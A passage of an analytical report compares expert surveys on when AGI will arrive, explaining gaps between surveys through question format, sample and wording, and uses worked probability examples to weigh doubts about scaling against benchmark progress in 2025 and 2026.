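Seniority and citations did not predict dates in the 2016 or 2023 surveys, and working at a university did not predict them in GovAI's 2019 data. But Field's 2025 interviews found company scientists much more confident than academics. The divide may have opened after 2019, or it may exist mainly at the few leading AI companies, whose staff GovAI did not separate from the rest of industry.

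A difference between groups explains a difference between surveys only if the surveys contain those groups in different proportions. About 39% of GovAI's respondents had a first degree from Asia, as did about 39% of those who answered AI Impacts' 2023 question about every task and whose region is known. Region therefore can't explain why the predicted wait was 41 years in one survey and 24 in the other.

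### The date of asking

The forecast wait for an event gets shorter as time passes, even if the forecast date stays the same. Someone who always answers "2060" predicts a wait of 44 years in 2016 and 38 years in 2022. AI Impacts' respondents came close to this, with their median date moving only from 2061 to 2060 over those six years. The median then moved to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024, a shift of 18 years in about two and a half.

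Comparing the AI Impacts surveys gives the best measure of how the date of asking affects the answers, because AI Impacts kept its definition throughout. Each round drew a new sample, and in 2023 the team widened its list from two publication venues to six. But Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the original two held much the same views as the full sample. They also tested the change from 2022 to 2023 among people who answered in the fixed-probabilities format and found a p-value of 0.0001. The shift outweighed the format effect. Even the 34-year wait for fixed years in 2023 is shorter than the 37 years the team reports for both formats combined in 2022.

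The later dates in the forecast moved the most. The year with a 10% chance moved only from 2029 to 2027. AI Impacts also asked about the same 32 specific tasks in both years, such as folding laundry or writing a history essay, and their median dates came forward by an average of one year. Researchers seem to have become a little more optimistic about the next few years and much more optimistic about the 2040s. This can happen without any news about distant AI, because a slightly faster pace compounds over decades.

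Comparisons of specific tasks over a longer period are less reliable because the results depend heavily on the pooling method. Using their own method, Zhang and colleagues report that GovAI's 2019 respondents gave earlier dates for 13 of 18 milestones than researchers had given in 2016. Their supplement also gives the dates under AI Impacts' method, which moved earlier for only 7 of the 18 and later for 11. Using its own method, AI Impacts found that 15 of 18 tasks had later dates in its 2022 and 2023 surveys than in 2016.

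Each milestone had only about 25 to 50 forecasts, and a few people gave dates centuries away, so the handling of extreme answers can change the direction of the result. The claim that researchers grew more optimistic about specific tasks between 2016 and 2019 therefore depends heavily on the statistical method, although for writing a bestseller and proving publishable theorems it holds under both methods. GovAI's stricter wording also tends to produce later dates, because it refers to when a milestone is achieved, not just when it is feasible.

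### Twenty-five years or forty-one

The 2018 attendees and GovAI's 2019 respondents estimated when nearly the same event would happen. In both surveys, machines had to be collectively able to do about 90% of the tasks people are paid to do. The median estimate was 25 years among the attendees and 41 years among GovAI's respondents.

The timing of the surveys probably explains little of the difference, because they were just over a year apart, in a period when AI Impacts' median year hardly changed. Pooling the answers doesn't explain it either, because the attendees' median answer was 25 years and their pooled curve gives 24.8.

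The format can explain a good deal. The attendees had only fixed probabilities, while GovAI mixed the two formats. Suppose that GovAI's 41 years is the geometric mean of the waits in its two formats, and that one wait is 0.57 times the other. If the longer one is L, then

√(L × 0.57L) = 41,

which makes L about 54 years and the shorter wait about 31. With the attendees' format, then, GovAI would have got about 31 years. That leaves six years for the people and the wording.

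The Prague conference probably accounts for most of those six. It supplied 45 of the 164 attendees, or 27%, and its coefficient for this event is −0.676, so its attendees gave waits about half as long. This lowers the whole sample by 0.27 × 0.676, or about 0.185, on the logarithmic scale, which multiplies the typical wait by 0.83. Dividing 25 by 0.83 gives about 30 years for the two mainstream conferences alone. Half of that is 15 years, which is consistent with the median that the journal version of the survey reports for Prague.

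The steps from one survey to the other are then:

- 41 years: GovAI, both formats
- about 31 years: GovAI, fixed probabilities only (estimated)
- about 30 years: attendees of the two mainstream conferences (estimated)
- 25 years: all attendees

On this reckoning, format accounts for about ten of the 16 years and Prague for about five, with one left over.

All of this is a rough estimate. Zhang and colleagues plotted a curve for each format but published no table of medians by format for their new respondents, so the 31 years depends on an assumption about how the formats combine. An ordinary mean gives a similar figure of 30 years, and using AI Impacts' ratio of one half instead of 0.57 gives 29.

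The uncertainty in the ratio matters far more. A coefficient of −0.570 that is significant at the 1% level could have a 95% interval as wide as −1.0 to −0.14. The ratio would then lie between 0.37 and 0.87, and GovAI's wait with fixed probabilities would lie between 25 and 38 years. The format could therefore explain anywhere from three years of the gap to all of it.

The remaining one-year difference also looks too small. The attendees estimated when machines could feasibly work at or above the level of a typical human. That is an easier standard than GovAI's, which should have made GovAI's date later. Either researchers pay little attention to how the standard is defined, as the near-identical dates for quite different definitions suggest, or errors in the estimate happen to hide the effect.

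### Where the surveys agree

Researchers disagree widely in every survey that reports individual answers, and the disagreement extends to narrow events. In 2019 GovAI asked 17 researchers how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of an AI writing a *New York Times* bestseller. Their answers ranged from 3 to 1,000 years, with a median of 15. In the 2018 survey, personal traits explained little of the disagreement about broader automation.

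Zhang and colleagues found no correlation between researchers' forecasts for particular tasks and their dates for human-level AI (p = 0.70). If researchers based their long-range dates on the abilities they expected along the way, those who expected the milestones early should also have expected human-level AI early. Many may instead answer the question about human-level AI from a general impression, which would help explain why format and wording can change their answers so much.

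The median year also moved little between 2016 and 2022, but the evidence for this is thinner than the matching dates suggest, because it comes mainly from AI Impacts' question about tasks. GovAI's 2019 median of 2060 fits the pattern, though it is for an easier event. GovAI's panel and AI Impacts' median for every occupation both moved later in that period, though the panel's change was not significant.

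The evidence that dates moved earlier after 2022 comes only from the AI Impacts series. It is strong within that series, since the median date for the automation of all occupations also moved 48 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. But no other survey in the table asked researchers the same date question both before and after 2022. GovAI's dates come from 2019, and LEAP has published only one set.

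Forecasts on the website Metaculus also moved earlier. Grace and colleagues report that the median year forecast there for AGI went from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. But Metaculus is open to anyone, and its users can read the AI Impacts surveys before they forecast, so their agreement with the surveys is not independent confirmation.

LEAP can't confirm the trend either. Its experts answered more than a year after AI Impacts' 2024 respondents and gave a later date, 2050 compared with 2042. They also answered a different question, and most of them are not AI researchers.

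## Can scaling fall short and AGI still be near?

In AAAI's survey, 76% of respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Yet AI Impacts' median forecast for when machines will be able to do every task moved earlier, to 2047 in 2023 and to 2042 in 2024. Researchers seem to expect AGI within about two decades even though they doubt that they know how to build it.

Scaling can fall short and AGI can still be near if somebody invents the missing methods soon. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, seems to believe both. According to *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he has named several things AI still lacks and expects researchers to supply them soon. The writer can't see what justifies this confidence, since Hassabis doesn't seem sure his list is complete. That is a fair complaint about his timing,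 but it doesn't make his position inconsistent.

Some of AAAI's panel also allowed for this possibility. The chapter of AAAI's report on robots and other AI with a body, chaired by Alan Mackworth, says that nobody can yet build such a system with human-level ability across a broad range of tasks. But it also says that the field may already have "some (or most?)" of the building blocks, and that there seem to be no intrinsic obstacles so far.

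The missing methods may also build on existing models, although the Live Science headline *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* suggests that the field must start again. Developers make reasoning models by further training a language model, so the money they spent scaling the original model wasn't wasted.

### A worked example for 2045

Suppose a researcher gives scaling a 15% chance of being enough, so she ticks "unlikely" in AAAI's survey. If scaling is enough, she sees a 90% chance of AGI by 2045. If it isn't, she sees a 45% chance that new methods will produce AGI by then. Her overall chance of AGI by 2045 is

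0.15 × 0.90 + 0.85 × 0.45 = 0.135 + 0.3825 ≈ 52%.

Her median year is therefore just before 2045, between AI Impacts' last two medians. About three quarters of the 52% comes from new methods.

Her view of scaling barely affects her date. If she halves the chance that scaling is enough to 7.5%, the total falls only to 48%. If she lowers the chance of new methods arriving by 2045 from 45% to 25%, the total falls to 35%. AAAI asked about scaling, which matters less here, and the answers don't show how likely respondents think new methods are to arrive by 2045.

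The 15% is her own probability and can't be calculated from the survey, because the 76% is a share of people. AAAI would have reported 76% if the doubters all gave scaling a 5% chance and everyone else gave it 50%, which averages to 16%. It would also have reported 76% if the doubters gave it 35% and everyone else 80%, which averages to 46%.

### Why 2030 is harder

By the same arithmetic, doubts about scaling are much harder to reconcile with early dates for AGI. Suppose a researcher gives scaling a 20% chance of being enough, and generously assume that, if it is, it will certainly produce AGI by 2030. To reach a 50% chance of AGI by 2030, she needs another 30 percentage points from the 80% of cases in which scaling isn't enough. In those cases, a new method would need at least a 0.30 / 0.80 = 37.5% chance of succeeding by 2030.

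The table shows the chance she would need under other views of scaling. The last column replaces the generous assumption with a 60% chance that scaling reaches AGI by 2030 if it eventually works.

| Chance that scaling is enough | Needed from new methods, if scaling is certain to deliver by 2030 | Needed, if scaling has a 60% chance of delivering by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47% | 49% |
| 20% | 37.5% | 47.5% |
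| 35% | 23% | 45% |
| 50% | 0% | 40% |

A 37.5% chance by 2030 is a bold forecast for something nobody has invented yet. Counting from the start of 2025, it works out to about 7.5% a year for six years, compared with about 2.8% a year for the earlier example of 45% by 2045. Researchers would also need time to turn the new method into a working system. The transformer appeared in 2017 and ChatGPT in late 2022. If the gap were similar, the new method would have had to exist by about 2025 to produce AGI by 2030.

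New methods can spread faster when they build on existing models, though. DeepSeek released a model similar to OpenAI's o1 only four months after o1 came out.

AAAI's result is therefore a real difficulty for the shortest timelines, at least for anyone who trusts its respondents. Executives at AI companies have given some of these. Fortune (2025) quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic as saying that AGI "could come as early as 2026", and Sam Altman of OpenAI as saying that systems starting to point to AGI were coming into view. (Amodei's year is the early end of a range, so he may well have given it less than even odds.)

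The AI Impacts forecast doesn't have this problem, because its pooled curve for 2023 reaches only 20% in 2031. If scaling has a 20% chance of being enough and half of that chance falls before the end of 2031, scaling accounts for 10 of those 20 points. If scaling isn't enough, new methods need only a 12.5% chance of success by 2031 to account for the other 10.

Someone who doubts that scaling will reach AGI can still defend an early date by arguing that large models will help find the missing method. If scaling produces AI that is good at AI research, a breakthrough by 2030 becomes more likely. Many of the people Field interviewed in 2025 thought scaling would at least produce such AI.

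AI Impacts asked about a related argument, that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. Grace and colleagues report that the median answer in both 2022 and 2023 was about an even chance that this is broadly correct. But a forecast of AGI by 2030 depends on AI speeding up progress well before it does nearly all the research, and the survey answers don't show how many researchers expect that.

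### Other explanations for the gap

Perhaps hardly anyone holds both views, and the two surveys reached different people. The doubts about scaling would then come from university researchers and the early dates from company staff. Two thirds of AAAI's respondents were mainly affiliated with academia, and Field found the same divide in interviews.

AI Impacts, however, invited people because they had published at leading venues, not because they worked at companies. In 2023 it added four venues, including AAAI's own conference, and this hardly changed the answers.

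Suppose the two surveys had reached the same 100 people. In 2023, half of those asked to supply years put the 50% point no more than 20 years away, which would be 50 of the 100. If 76 of the 100 doubted scaling, only 24 didn't. Even if all 24 were among the 50 with early dates, the other 26, a majority of that group, would doubt scaling.

This conclusion holds unless the two surveys sampled very different groups of researchers. The groups may differ somewhat, because AAAI's community has a long tradition of work on logic and planning, while the two venues AI Impacts first surveyed are machine learning conferences. Specialists in logic have less reason to expect much from larger neural networks.

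Different definitions could also explain the gap, though at first they seem to widen it. AI Impacts asked about machines doing every task, including physical ones, which is harder than most definitions of AGI require. Anyone who expects machines to do every task by 2042 should therefore expect AGI by then.

But AAAI didn't define AGI, and some respondents may have pictured a machine that works the way a person does. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, also on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines AGI as a system that can think, plan, learn and solve problems "like a human does". A machine that needs a million examples to learn what a child learns from three wouldn't meet this definition, even if it did every job better and more cheaply than people. Someone who defines AGI this way could expect scaling to produce machines that do every task by 2042 and still think it wouldn't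 produce AGI. AAAI's published answers don't show how common this view was.

The timing of the surveys explains very little. AI Impacts sent out its fourth survey in December 2024, while AAAI's panel was still working on its report. AAAI's respondents and the people who gave the 2042 median all answered before most of the gains of 2025 and 2026, so both results may be out of date. Researchers today might give earlier dates and have fewer doubts about scaling.

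Another poll gives some indirect support to the idea that many people hold both views. *Thoughts on artificial general intelligence*, from Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University in North Carolina, reports a survey of 231 experts and analysts in autumn 2023. Asked whether there would be scientific consensus by 2040 that AGI had arrived, 49% said this was somewhat or very unlikely, 45% said it was likely and 6% didn't know. The two "unlikely" options resemble AAAI's "unlikely" and "very unlikely", but the share of people who chose them was 27 points lower, even though this question had a deadline and AAAI's apparently had none.

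If people who doubted scaling generally also doubted that AGI was near, the two shares should have been closer. The comparison is loose, though, because the respondents were different people and because of the wording about scientific consensus.

### What counts as a current approach

Much of the progress since the survey has come from reasoning models, reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding good results) and agents that use tools. These gains count against the 76% only if such methods were already "current approaches" when people answered.

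Taken literally, they were. In AAAI's report, the chapter on reasoning mentions large reasoning models and cites DeepSeek's R1 paper. The chapter on factual accuracy describes models that use calculators, databases and planning software. The chapter on agents, written in late 2024, describes a surge of startups hoping to sell agents built on language models, and some survey respondents were already using such agents. Reinforcement learning is decades old.

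But many respondents probably took "scaling up" to mean training larger models on more text. A reasoning model also takes more computing power, in training and when it answers, but developers had to change what they trained it to do.

Consider a researcher who divides the possibilities as follows:

- 15%: larger models trained on more text are enough
- 40%: reaching AGI also takes more reinforcement learning and better use of tools
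- 45%: it takes something nobody has invented

A researcher might put the chance that scaling is enough at 15% if she reads the question narrowly and 55% if she reads it broadly. She would tick "unlikely" on the first reading and "likely" on the second.

Her date is the same under either reading of the question. If she puts the chance of AGI by 2045 at 90%, 80% and 30% in the three cases, her overall chance is 59% either way. But the reading changes what she can learn from new results. A breakthrough by a reasoning model is evidence for scaling if she reads the question broadly, and evidence that text alone wasn't enough if she reads it narrowly.

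### The evidence of 2025 and 2026

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new grid, which makes memorised answers less useful. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 model scored 3%, according to the forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. The writer took this as clear evidence that the best models were far below human-level general intelligence, but added that a human-level score wouldn't show that a model had reached that level of intelligence.

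By the end of that year, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 54.2%. The writer's caution about high scores still applies, but the low score no longer supports the claim about the best models.

Scores in mathematics have jumped similarly. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of advanced mathematics problems. QbitAI, a Chinese technology news site, reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that the best score was about 5% at the tier's launch in July 2025, and that GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026. Epoch AI corrected many of the problems in between, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections can't plausibly explain such a large gap.

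Neither result shows how much of the gain came from scale, but the ARC Prize Foundation's results on the newer ARC-AGI-3 give a hint. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, then 99.9% the same day with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The model was the same size both times, so the extra 37 points came from how the software used it.

The benchmarks cover only part of what AAAI's panel thought was missing. The table takes the panel's list from The Decoder.

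| Gap on the panel's list | Do the new results address it? |
|---|---|
| Long-term planning | Partly. ARC-AGI-3 requires a series of actions, and METR's measurements show AI completing longer software tasks. |
| Continuous learning | No. A model can pick up a rule during one puzzle without keeping it for the next. |
| Memory for past events | Hardly. Software that manages what a model keeps in view may stand in for memory in a single task. |
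| Causal reasoning | Partly. In ARC-AGI-3 a system can try an action and see what follows, but only in small artificial worlds. |
| Interaction with the real world | No. All three benchmarks run entirely on a computer. |

The table omits FrontierMath because hard mathematics wasn't on the list. FrontierMath also tests the kind of work at which AI already did best. *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), distinguishes work that is easy to check, such as mathematics and coding, from work that isn't, as some of Field's interviewees did.

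AISI mostly interviewed experts who think that scaling language models will be enough for AGI. These experts still named many of the gaps on the panel's list, and most agreed that current systems fail to produce original insights of scientific value. Some thought AGI would be impossible without continual learning. Researchers on both sides of the scaling debate see much the same problems but disagree about whether scaling will solve them, so the gaps a researcher names don't indicate whether they think it will be enough.

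The institute also suggests signs of progress that would be more informative than another mathematics score, such as winning essay prizes with human judges, getting AI-written papers into leading journals, and doing well in field tests. In one field test, Anthropic had its Claude model run a vending machine, but it didn't make a profit.

Commentators outside AISI disagree about the remaining gaps. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* concludes that the biggest remaining challenges, visual processing and continual learning, look tractable. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* also lists continual learning, along with generalisation, reliability, data efficiency, learning from video and planning at several levels of detail. Its writer claims that language models have made no progress on any of them. The ARC-AGI-2 scores make this claim hard to defend for generalisation, which the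 test was designed to measure, but it is easier to defend for continual learning.

In September 2026, Yann LeCun still called language models "not a viable path" to human-level AI, according to the French magazine Alliancy. He wants AI to learn how the physical world works from sources such as video, and has long argued that a system can't learn this from text alone. Benchmarks made of coloured grids and mathematics problems can't test that claim, so their results do little to weaken his objection.

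The panel's chapter on embodied AI goes further than LeCun and argues that passively watching video won't teach a machine how to act either. If that is right, robots need to learn by doing, and progress on desk work is a poor guide to when machines could do every task.

In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that neural networks alone would remain unreliable and that AI needs to combine them with explicit symbols and rules. The ARC-AGI-2 gains weaken his argument about unfamiliar problems. But many of today's systems write and run programs to check their own work, which is arguably the kind of hybrid he recommended, so he can claim some of the progress as support for his view. In September 2026 he disputed that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, according to the Spanish newspaper Expansión.

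How far should a doubter move? Suppose she gave scaling, read broadly, a 20% chance in early 2025. She thinks gains this fast had an 80% chance of happening if scaling is enough, and a 40% chance if it isn't, since AI has mastered many earlier benchmarks without becoming AGI. By Bayes' rule, her new probability is

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.16 / 0.48 ≈ 33%.

She would still tick "unlikely". But if we generously assume that scaling would deliver AGI by 2030 if it works, the chance she must give new methods to reach even odds by then falls from 37.5% to 25%. If she thinks the gains were equally likely whether or not scaling works, she should stay at 20%. The result depends heavily on that 40%, which people who distrust benchmarks will set higher.

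### Asking the same people both questions

The Cybernews poll of October 2026 included both questions, but its 103 respondents are too few to estimate precisely how many people hold both views. If a quarter of them thought current methods were enough, that would be about 26 people, and any percentage near 50% within that group would have a margin of error of about 19 points.

A better survey would define AGI and list the methods that count as current, with a cut-off date. It would then ask each person for:

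- the chance that scaling those methods would be enough
- the chance of AGI by 2030 and by 2045 if it is
- the chance of AGI by 2030 and by 2045 if it isn't

Analysts could combine the answers as in the examples above to get a date for each person. They should also ask a random half of the sample directly for the chance of AGI by those years, without mentioning scaling. If the two halves gave very different forecasts, the scaling questions would be affecting people's answers, and nobody could treat either forecast as a settled opinion.

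The forum post about Hassabis suggests going further and asking for separate forecasts of continual learning, planning, creative ideas and other missing pieces. The writer guesses that this would lead many people to give later dates, and it probably would, but those dates wouldn't necessarily be more accurate. Suppose someone gives each of five pieces a 70% chance of arriving by 2035. If the pieces are independent, the chance of having all five by then is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If one breakthrough would deliver all five, the chance is 70%. Multiplying the separate answers would give a date far too late for anyone who expects one idea to solve several problems at once.

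The survey would therefore also have to ask about all the pieces together. Even then, the order of the questions could affect the answers, as it may have when AI Impacts asked about particular jobs before asking about all jobs.
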